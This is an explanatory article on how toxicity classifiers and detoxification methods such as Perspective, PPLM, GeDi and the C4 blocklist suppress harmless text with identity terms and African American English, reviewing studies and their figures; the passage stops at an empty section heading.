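# How toxicity penalties on language models suppress identity terms and dialects

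## Toxicity scores, penalties and where their errors come from

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from web text that contains insults, slurs and hateful remarks, and developers try to stop them from repeating such language. Many methods use a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or offensive. These scores contain systematic errors. An early classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse, gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man", as Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. "Gay" is an identity term, a word that names a social group. A language model that learns to avoid whatever such a classifier flags may become worse at handling harmless text about gay men or in a dialect that the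 classifier misjudges. Collateral suppression is this loss of a model's ability or willingness to read and write harmless text, caused by a penalty on toxic text.

### What a toxicity score measures

The best-known toxicity classifier is Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service that opened in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive people out of a discussion. This definition depends on how readers react, but the service receives only the text, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, also found that the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the annotation scheme behind the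 labels accepted either one.

Perspective began as a tool for comment sections and was later used in developing language models. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful training data. In the 2026 review, 29 papers used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Its mistakes could therefore affect both the data a model learned from and the scores the model received.

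### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers measure how well it predicts a text of N tokens with the loss, the average negative log-probability:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Higher values of either mean worse prediction.

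If a model gives the four tokens in "She at the library" the invented probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 4.61, 0.69 and 1.61. The loss is the average of these, 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model predicts as poorly as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

Now suppose that a developer detoxifies the model, which can mean any change to training data, training or generation meant to make it write less toxic text. The change cuts the probability of "at" straight after "She" to a sixteenth of its old value and leaves the other three tokens' probabilities unchanged. The perplexity doubles to 20 and the loss rises by 0.69. If the loss on "She is at the library" rises by only 0.10, the loss gap between the two sentences is 0.59. The loss gap compares rises in loss because the model may well have predicted one variety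 worse than the other before detoxification.

### African American English

African American English (AAE), which papers also call AAVE or African American Language, is a variety that many but not all Black Americans speak, as do some other people. AAE allows speakers to leave out a form of "to be" where Mainstream American English, the comparison variety, requires one, so "She at the library" is a well-formed sentence. Linguists call this the zero copula. AAE also allows several negative words to express one negation, as in "I ain't bothering nobody", an example in *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025). A possessive followed by "ass" can act as a pronoun, so "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and is not an insult.

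These are rules of grammar, so speakers who follow them aren't making mistakes, but a classifier can easily score their sentences as toxic. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. The sentences are paired texts, meaning that they say the same thing and differ only in dialect, so their content can't explain the difference in score.

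### Identity terms in the training comments

Dixon and colleagues traced the "I am a gay man" error to the classifier's training data. The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had marked as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. "Queer" appeared in 0.30 percent of the toxic comments and 0.06 percent of all comments, and "homosexual" in 0.80 and 0.20 percent. The imbalance was slight for "black", at 0.70 and 0.60 percent, and there was none for "atheist".

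About 9.6 percent of the comments in a held-out sample of the same data were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic is roughly 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58 percent. For "black", the same calculation gives 11 percent, close to the average. Within this collection, the word "gay" was good evidence of toxicity, so a classifier that relied on it made fewer errors in training. That reliance causes errors when the classifier is applied to text where gay people talk about their own lives.

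Adding harmless examples partly corrected the problem, as expected if a shortage of them was the cause. The Jigsaw team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the toxic share for each affected term back in line with the rest of the data. The variation between terms in false positive rates (the shares of harmless texts flagged as toxic) fell by about 29 percent. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce this variation, and neither addition changed overall accuracy much. The method also requires a list of affected terms, which the team compiled by hand.

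Results from HateCheck, a 2021 suite of test sentences in which hateful and harmless examples share the same offensive word, offer some support for this explanation. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, four classifiers judged harmless profanity ("That's a great fucking idea") almost perfectly, but were right only 18 to 40 percent of the time on slurs that members of the insulted group had reclaimed. Friendly swearing is common in training data and friendly uses of slurs are rare, so this is the pattern one would expect if the classifiers' accuracy depended on how many examples of each use they had seen.

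### Annotators and African American English

The dialect errors come partly from the training labels, so no word list would have repaired them. Sap and colleagues began with two collections of tweets that researchers commonly used to train hate speech classifiers, and estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model of word use. In the first, of about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" correlated with AAE at r = 0.42. In the second, of about 100,000, "abusive" correlated with AAE at r = 0.35.

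The correlation may partly reflect how the tweets were chosen. The compilers of the first collection searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, so the AAE tweets they found may have been unusually coarse. To test whether annotators were also misreading the dialect, the researchers had crowd workers judge the same sample of 1,351 tweets under three conditions that differed only in what the workers were told. Each tweet received five judgements per condition. The control group saw only the tweet. Under "dialect priming", workers also saw its estimated dialect and a note that dialect can indicate an author's race. Under "race priming", they read that the author was probably Black.

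| Workers who answered "yes" for AAE tweets | Control | Dialect priming | Race priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of priming significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only race priming had a significant effect on ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves. A single line of context removed more than a quarter of the "yes" answers to the broader question, which is a large change for labels used as ground truth for classifiers.

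The experiment does not establish which labels were right. About three quarters of the workers were White, and there were no ratings from a panel of AAE speakers for comparison. The primed workers also read that certain words are harmless when Black speakers use them, which nearly told them the answer, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators' beliefs matter as well as their knowledge. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study, from 2022, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

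Classifiers then widened the gap. Among tweets that annotators had marked as harmless, a classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the first collection flagged 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0 percent of those in what they call White-aligned English. The classifier was about five times as likely to wrongly flag a tweet in AAE, even measured against labels that are probably biased against the dialect.

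To check whether single words explained the correlations, the team removed all tweets containing a given word, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Nearly all the correlations remained. The exception was the label "hateful" in the second collection, whose correlation with AAE mostly disappeared without the tweets that contained two forms of one reclaimed slur. The association between AAE and toxicity is therefore mostly spread over many words, which matters for any method that penalizes single words.

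Zhou (2020), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used the language model GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into mainstream English, and changed a tweet's label from "toxic" to "harmless" wherever a classifier found the translation harmless. Training on the corrected labels reduced false alarms on AAE more than training methods that kept the original labels. The translations were noisy and Zhou offers the method only as a proof of concept, but the result fits the view that much of the dialect error comes from the labels.

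### Classifier bias in current systems

Newer classifiers have mostly replaced the ones in these studies, but the errors have persisted. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. They swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. "Gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the majority-group term. The effect varied a good deal. OpenAI's service was the least biased in this test, and terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the term for white people.

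Ghimire ran the open classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in mainstream English, and found mean toxicity scores of 0.279 and 0.148 respectively. The tweets were not paired, and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so some of the gap may reflect what people were tweeting about.

Developers increasingly use general language models as judges instead of dedicated classifiers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 such models rated AAE texts as more toxic than their mainstream counterparts, though the average difference was only 0.091 points. All 19 rated the AAE texts lower on "professional tone", by an average of 0.774 points. Switching to such judges may therefore reduce the toxicity error but still leave AAE at a disadvantage through ratings that aren't treated as toxicity scores.

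Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested five open systems, including two recent guard models (language models that check text for safety), in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The study compares languages, so it is only indirect evidence about AAE, but it gives little reason to think that newer systems have stopped relying on surface form.

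### Where toxicity is detected and where the penalty falls

A toxicity penalty is a signal, applied during training or generation, that lowers the probability of text judged toxic. Its designer chooses how much text the detector judges at a time and how much text the penalty applies to, and these two choices are easy to confuse. The detector may judge a word, a sentence or a whole text, while the penalty may apply to a token, a sentence, an answer or a document.

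A method can detect toxicity in text units of one size and penalize units of another. A developer who deletes every web page containing a word from a blocklist detects toxicity in words and penalizes documents. Vocabulary shifting instead detects toxicity in documents and penalizes tokens. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The method learns from toxicity labels on whole documents how strongly each token in the vocabulary is associated with toxic text. During generation, it adds βW·t to the model's raw scores for the next token, where W holds the learned associations, t encodes toxicity or its absence, and β sets the strength of the adjustment.

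| Penalty falls on | Example of a method | Harmless text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Continue training only on documents with low toxicity scores | Everything harmless in the documents left out |
| Answer | Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer | The harmless parts of a low-scoring answer |
| Sentence | Reinforcement learning with a toxicity reward per sentence | The other words in a flagged sentence |
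| Token | A word filter that sets the probability of listed words to zero | Every harmless use of those words |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The scores often come from a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. Penalties on sentences, spans or tokens are called fine-grained.

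The last column shows the appeal of a fine-grained penalty, which can discourage one abusive sentence in a long answer without discouraging the rest. This works only if the detector flags the right words. Suppose it wrongly flags "I saw his ass yesterday" on a long web page. Dropping the page removes one page from the training data, and most of its words will appear elsewhere. A penalty on the token "ass" spares the rest of the page but falls entirely on a piece of AAE grammar, and does so wherever the detector makes the same mistake. Finer penalties could thus reduce collateral suppression or concentrate it, and experiments are needed to determine which.

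### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Gehman and colleagues created RealToxicityPrompts, the test that most later work adopted to check whether a penalty worked. It contains 100,000 sentence beginnings from English web text. To build it, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores them all.

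Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.48. After further training on non-toxic documents, they fell to 0.37 and 0.23. The word filter lowered them only to 0.48 and 0.43, because much toxic text contains no listed word.

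Both numbers depend on how many continuations the model writes. If every continuation had a 2.6 percent chance of being toxic, the probability of toxicity would be 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 0.48, with 25 continuations and 0.23 with 10. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for PPLM, a compute-intensive method, so its score of 0.17 is probably lower than it would be with 25.

The metrics have a more serious limitation here, because they measure only the toxicity that Perspective finds in a model's output, and Perspective overestimates toxicity in text with identity terms and in AAE. A model could therefore score better if it stopped writing "gay". The benchmark also doesn't test whether the model has become worse at predicting harmless text, a loss that researchers measured in detoxified models the following year.

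Scores from different years are not comparable either. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the benchmark, the number of prompts counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. A model could therefore seem less toxic than its predecessor only because it was scored with a later version of Perspective. The metrics are still in common use. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) list them among the standard ones but name the suppression of dialect and identity expression as an open problem.

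Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on comment data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. Newer guard models such as Llama Guard let users define harm in the prompt. This gives auditors more control, but scores from teams that use different prompts don't measure the same thing.

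## Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, tested on two dialects

The errors of a toxicity classifier matter for a language model only if they change what the model learns or writes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested whether they do in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and measured how well it then handled harmless tweets in AAE, in mainstream English and with identity terms. GPT-2 medium has about 345 million parameters and was superseded long ago, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current models. The experiment is still useful because later studies took up its question and two of its four methods already intervene at every token.

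### The four methods

The simplest method, which Xu and colleagues call DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), is to continue training the model on text that annotators marked as non-toxic. The developer relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities while it adapts to new data, and does not penalize toxic words directly. Developers select whole comments, so a harmless comment mislabeled as toxic drops out entirely.

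PPLM steers the model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) trained a small toxicity classifier that reads GPT-2's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the text so far. Before each new token, PPLM calculates which changes to those numbers would lower the classifier's toxicity score. It shifts them slightly in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then picks the token. Two further steps keep the output fluent by keeping it close to the original model's. With prompts built to provoke racist output, the toxic share of GPT-2's texts fell from 63.6 to 4.6 percent, but with the plain prompt "Blacks" it rose from 8 to 10 percent.

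GeDi, the method of *GeDi* (2020), adjusts the probabilities of the next token directly. A second, smaller language model estimates, for every candidate token, how likely the text is to be non-toxic if that token comes next. GeDi multiplies the original probability by this estimate raised to a power ω, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ p(token | earlier tokens) × q(non-toxic | earlier tokens and token)^ω

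Suppose the second model puts the chance of a non-toxic text at 0.9 for one candidate and 0.5 for another (invented numbers). At ω = 0.3, the second candidate loses 16 percent of its probability relative to the first. At ω = 5 it loses 95 percent, and at GeDi's default of 30 it keeps about one part in 45 million.

Output filtering is the crudest of the four. The model writes ten continuations and a classifier picks the least toxic one. Filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it can't change its perplexity.

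GeDi scores and penalizes each candidate token separately, so it is a fine-grained penalty in the strict sense. PPLM also acts at every token, but its classifier takes an average over the text so far as input. If acting token by token were enough to protect harmless text, these two methods should have damaged it less than continued training on whole comments did.

### Training comments and test tweets

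All four methods used Civil Comments, a collection of English online comments with toxicity labels, which Jigsaw released for a competition. Xu and colleagues dropped every comment that 10 to 50 percent of its annotators had called toxic, which removed many of the disputed cases.

The paired tweets came from an earlier study of GPT-2, *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). The researchers picked 2,019 tweets of at least 15 words that a statistical model had assigned to AAE with at least 99.9 percent confidence. They paid crowd workers to translate the tweets into mainstream English, then had AAE speakers check 156 of the pairs. Native speakers judged that 90 percent of these pairs kept the meaning, and people who switch between the dialects judged that 95 percent did.

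However, the tweet and its translation in each pair differ in more than dialect. Translators had to add proper punctuation, delete emoticons and spell out abbreviations, so "lol" might become "That's funny". They also had to keep swear words but replace the n-word. A tidied translation is probably easier to predict than a raw tweet, whatever the tweet's dialect.

For identity terms, Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 tweets that Perspective had not scored as toxic and that contained at least one of 26 words, such as "lesbian", "muslim" and "latina". They had no matching set of tweets with majority-group words such as "straight" or "Christian". The closest comparison is the set of translated mainstream tweets, which also differ from the identity tweets in topic and tidiness.

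### Perplexity after detoxification

The table gives the perplexity of each version of the model on each set of tweets and, in brackets, the factor by which it rose.

| Tweets | GPT-2 | Continued training | PPLM | GeDi (ω = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mainstream | 70 | 222 (3.2×) | 160 (2.3×) | 202 (2.9×) |
| Non-toxic, mainstream | 62 | 156 (2.5×) | 133 (2.1×) | 95 (1.5×) |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (2.8×) | 425 (2.2×) | 328 (1.7×) |
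| Non-toxic, identity terms | 129 | 425 (3.3×) | 555 (4.3×) | 384 (3.0×) |

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. All three methods raised perplexity on the identity-term tweets by at least as large a factor as on toxic tweets, which were the intended target. With PPLM, the factor was nearly twice as large on the identity-term tweets as on the toxic ones.

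The effect on dialect is much weaker than the effect on identity terms at these settings. Xu and colleagues call the increase in perplexity on AAE disproportionately large, which is true in points, since continued training added 347 on AAE and 94 on mainstream English. But perplexity is exponential in loss, so the same rise in loss adds more points to text that the model already predicted badly, and GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was three times its mainstream figure before detoxification. The loss gap avoids this problem by comparing the rises in loss directly. Between AAE and mainstream tweets, the gap is 0.11 for continued training, 0.03 for PPLM and 0.10 for GeDi. Between identity tweets and mainstream tweets, it is 0.27, 0.70 and 0.66 for the same three methods.

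Those last three numbers are relevant to whether finer penalties help. The two methods that steer every token raised perplexity on toxic tweets by less than continued training on whole comments did, but they produced a wider identity gap. Acting token by token therefore did not prevent the harm. The wider gap is what one would expect if a fine-grained penalty concentrates collateral suppression on the words that the detector gets wrong, but this is weak evidence because the methods differ in many other ways. For instance, continued training damaged the model's predictions on every kind of tweet, which leaves less room for a gap.

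### Stronger detoxification and the dialect gap

The main evidence for a dialect effect comes from Xu and colleagues' test of GeDi at increasing strengths. They raised the strength parameter ω in steps from 0 to 5 and divided the model's perplexity on AAE by its perplexity on mainstream English. The ratio was 3.1 with no detoxification, then rose to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and 384.5. The last ratio is 124 times the first, which means the gap in loss between the dialects grew by 4.8 nats per token. They report that the gap widened with strength for every method, but GeDi is the only example they work through.

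Much of the steepness comes from ω being an exponent in the formula. As ω grows, a modest difference between the second model's scores for the two dialects compounds. A developer who finds a tolerable gap at a mild setting therefore can't assume the gap will stay tolerable at a stronger one.

Xu and colleagues measured GeDi at a weight of 0.3 because its default of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities. The table therefore probably understates GeDi's effect on AAE in ordinary use.

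Perplexity on existing text can err the other way and exaggerate the damage to a model's writing. A single token with a probability near zero can give a whole tweet an enormous perplexity, whereas a model writing its own text just picks another token. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022), text generated with GeDi had a perplexity of 60, as scored by a larger GPT-2 model, against 25 for text from unmodified GPT-2 Large. GeDi clearly made the text less fluent, but by far less than an infinite perplexity would suggest.

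The average also doesn't show which tokens were penalized. A gap of 4.8 per token could come from a moderate penalty on every AAE token or an extreme one on a few, such as reclaimed slurs. These cases need different fixes, and only a breakdown by token would distinguish them.

### Crowd workers' judgements of the output

To evaluate the text the models generated, Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream tweets as prompts and had the models add 30 tokens to each. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose the better one on toxicity, fluency, style and topicality (whether the continuation follows sensibly from the prompt). Three workers judged each example.

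Every method produced less toxic text than plain GPT-2, but filtering helped little because GPT-2 rarely wrote even one harmless continuation of a toxic prompt. Detoxifying usually lowered the quality of the text. More than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi's text less topical than plain GPT-2's, and every method except continued training produced less fluent text.

On AAE prompts, the detoxified models did worse on every measure of quality, with the largest drop in topicality. All of them tended to change the subject, and workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality only half as often on AAE prompts as on mainstream ones. In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man for disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the mainstream version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which relates to the scene, but continued the AAE version with the unrelated "Mine uh unlimited number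 of vistors u".

GPT-2 was already poor at African American English (AAE) before detoxification. In a study by Groenwold and colleagues, crowd workers preferred the quality of its mainstream continuations 54.5 percent of the time and its AAE continuations 32.8 percent. Xu and colleagues compared each detoxified model with plain GPT-2 on the same prompt, so GPT-2's original weakness can't explain the whole drop.

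The prompts are a bigger problem. Some were toxic, and a model that changes the subject after an abusive opening is doing what its developer wanted. In the pair about the disrespectful man, the AAE prompt also contains a form of the n-word where the mainstream prompt has "guy", because the translation rules required it. The word is harmless in that tweet, so steering away from it is still collateral suppression, but the experiment can't separate a reaction to that one word from a reaction to AAE grammar. Sap and colleagues had found that the association between AAE and toxicity labels mostly remained when any single word was removed, and a similar check would have been useful here.

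The sample is small too. Fifty prompts and three workers give at most 150 judgements per method and dialect, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points or more. A halving of GeDi's topicality score is probably not noise, but smaller differences between methods could be. There is no sign that the raters had to know AAE, which matters for judging fluency and style in that dialect.

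### Label bias or unfamiliar text?

Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the training data, which are associations that don't reflect what makes a text toxic. AAE and identity terms appear too often under the label "toxic", for the reasons that Sap, Dixon and their colleagues had found. All four methods learn from such labels, either by training on comments marked as non-toxic or by using a model trained to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. The researchers chose four dissimilar methods to show that the fault lies in the labelled data and not in any one technique.

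This explanation fits identity terms well. The methods treated harmless tweets containing "gay" or "muslim" about the same as toxic ones, which is hard to attribute to anything except the words themselves. Testing tweets with majority-group words too would have made the case much stronger.

The AAE results could also come from a change of material rather than biased labels. The models were detoxified using online comments but tested on tweets, and Xu and colleagues concede that this mismatch causes part of the rise in perplexity. They say this about mainstream tweets, but it probably applies more strongly to AAE tweets. The mainstream versions are punctuated translations, which look more like comments than raw tweets do, so training on comments could favour them even if every label were right. The evidence they cite of label bias against AAE also comes from collections of tweets, and they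 do not measure the bias in Civil Comments. Continuing to train GPT-2 on a random sample of the same comments, including toxic ones, would have been a useful control. If the dialect gap had widened just as much, the labels would not have been the cause.

Xu and colleagues selected "non-toxic" tweets using Perspective, which overrates the toxicity of both AAE and identity terms. This could distort the results in either direction. Perspective will have removed harmless identity tweets that classifiers tend to misjudge, and a detoxified model would probably do worst on those. The true effect on identity terms may therefore be larger than the table shows. For the dialect pairs, they do not specify how they combined the scores of the two halves. If only the mainstream half had to pass, some of the AAE tweets contain words that any detoxified model would avoid, and the dialect gap looks larger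 than it would for milder AAE.

### Harms to speakers

Xu and colleagues worry most about AAE speakers who would have to code-switch, or change to mainstream English, to get a useful answer from a system that works badly in AAE. They regard this as a psychological burden as well as a nuisance, and expect that some people would stop using such systems.

They also describe a stigma that affects people who never use AAE. A system that avoids a group's name, or that treats only mainstream English as proper, can strengthen the belief that the group is an awkward subject or that its dialect is bad English. Their example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2018 would discuss Christianity but not Islam. The experiment supports their premise that the models handled some harmless language worse, but it did not measure how users react. Zo may also have worked quite differently from any of the four methods.

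### Later tests and newer models

Two later studies found similar effects. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), from DeepMind, found a larger loss on AAE than on mainstream English. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the work on GPT-2 Large with prompts that differed only in a gendered word. The perplexity gap between the two versions grew from 5.5 to 6.4 points with continued training and to 10.5 with PPLM, which they take as confirmation. However, their evidence concerns gender rather than dialect, and it comes from text the models wrote, whereas Xu and colleagues scored predictions of existing tweets.

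*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models, all far larger than GPT-2 at 14 to 70 billion parameters, preferred mainstream English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. Multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly. All six models had been trained to follow instructions, so the preference could come from that training, from the web text they learned from earlier, or from both.

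However, safety training may not always widen a dialect gap. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that language models give simpler answers to questions in AAE than to the same questions in mainstream English. When responding to AAE, an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 11 percent higher on a readability scale than the standard version, and the paper concluded that removing the safeguards seemed to make the disparity worse. Readability differs from collateral suppression, but the result is a reason to measure the effect of safety training on each new model instead of inferring it from GPT-2.

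## Filtering the C4 training corpus by word list and by toxicity score

The four methods tested on GPT-2 all changed a model that had already been trained on web text. Developers can also delete toxic pages before training, which removes the harmless sentences on those pages too. Researchers have studied two such filters on C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of web pages that Google built to train its T5 language model. One filter deletes every page that contains a word from a list, and the other deletes every page that scores above a threshold on Perspective.

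### The C4 blocklist

C4 starts from a copy of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl made in April 2019. C4's makers removed text fragments, placeholder text and non-English pages. They then removed every page containing an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs, one of them in a form that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

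To find out what the word list had removed, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without it. The list had cut the corpus from 395 to 365 million pages (8 percent) and from 198 to 156 billion tokens (21 percent). Deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and surviving pages about 430. Deleted pages were longer, as one would expect, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page and a long page is more likely to contain one.

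Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care.

The researchers also measured how strongly 22 kinds of identity mention were associated with deletion. The association was strongest for mentions of sexual orientation, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. This group included "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian", which suggests that part of the effect comes from sexual subject matter in general. In a random sample of 50 deleted pages, the researchers judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, and by the researchers' count most of the pages were the kind the list was meant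 to catch. Even so, if about a third of the deleted pages mentioning "gay" are inoffensive or non-sexual, the filter removes a lot of ordinary writing about gay people.

The differences by dialect were larger. The researchers used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets with location data, to label each page with its most likely variety of English.

| Most likely variety of the page | Share deleted by the list |
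|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page labelled African American English as one labelled White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web text.

The list also affected how T5 splits words into tokens. Google derived the model's English vocabulary from the filtered corpus, which contained no listed words, so T5 splits "sex" into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

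### Errors in the dialect labels

The 42 percent figure depends on a dialect model that often mislabels web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics to read C4 texts that the same model had labelled AAE. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23.0 percent of those above 90 percent. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The model was trained on tweets and had apparently learned to associate names such as "Lil Wayne" with AAE.

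The removal rate therefore describes pages with vocabulary typical of Black Twitter users, and fewer than half of these are clearly in AAE. The true rate for AAE could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues also ran a second classifier, which depends less on page labels and looks for 17 grammatical constructions. All 17 became rarer after the blocklist was applied. The zero copula, as in "he running", was the most common construction before filtering and lost much of its lead over the others afterwards. The blocklist contains no grammatical constructions, so this must be collateral suppression by document, in which pages are removed for swearing and the grammar on them is lost too.

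About 15 percent of the 447,032 pages labelled AAE before filtering shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, compared with 12 percent of the 280,604 that remained afterwards. These figures imply that lyrics account for only about a fifth of the deleted pages, although the matching method misses some lyrics.

The blocklist also partly worked as intended. The three readers judged the deleted pages to be inappropriate for a language model to write, and to be stereotyped, more often than the kept pages. But they hardly agreed with one another on either question, and their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance.

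Without the word list, the share of C4 pages labelled AAE would have risen only from 0.07 to 0.11 percent. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, since everyday conversation in AAE rarely appears on web pages. Still, of the 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity that they tested on another web corpus, 13 were more likely to discard AAE than mainstream English.

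### Word lists compared with classifiers

Trained classifiers can take context into account, unlike a word list, but they do not always filter more evenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared both kinds of filter on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot that named real people. The C4 list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. A small classifier used to build Dolma, an open training corpus, removed far less overall, but the relative imbalance was greater, at 0.9 and 0.3 percent. Perspective, with a high threshold of 0.8, removed nearly equal shares, at 0.13 and 0.11 percent.

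Some of the imbalance is intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer who wants to exclude pornography will lose more mentions of women than of men even with a perfect filter.

For transgender people, the choice of filter made more difference. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, collected sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within this set, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5 and 23.0 percent, respectively. These rates are useful for comparing filters, but they don't give the chance that a filter would delete an ordinary sentence about a transgender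 person. They also include pornographic sentences, so part of the C4 list's 28-point difference may again come from the intended removal of pornography.

Three recent guard models, Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, showed the same pattern as the word list. They flagged transgender mentions between 1.5 and 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and their classifications matched those of the C4 list more closely than those of any other filter. Even a model with eight billion parameters may therefore depend heavily on the words in a simple list.

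Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. That figure overstates the usual error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two annotators from similar backgrounds are also too few to settle what counts as harmful.

It is hard to know which of these filters current models use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 described no filter for harmful training text.

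### Training on pages with low toxicity scores

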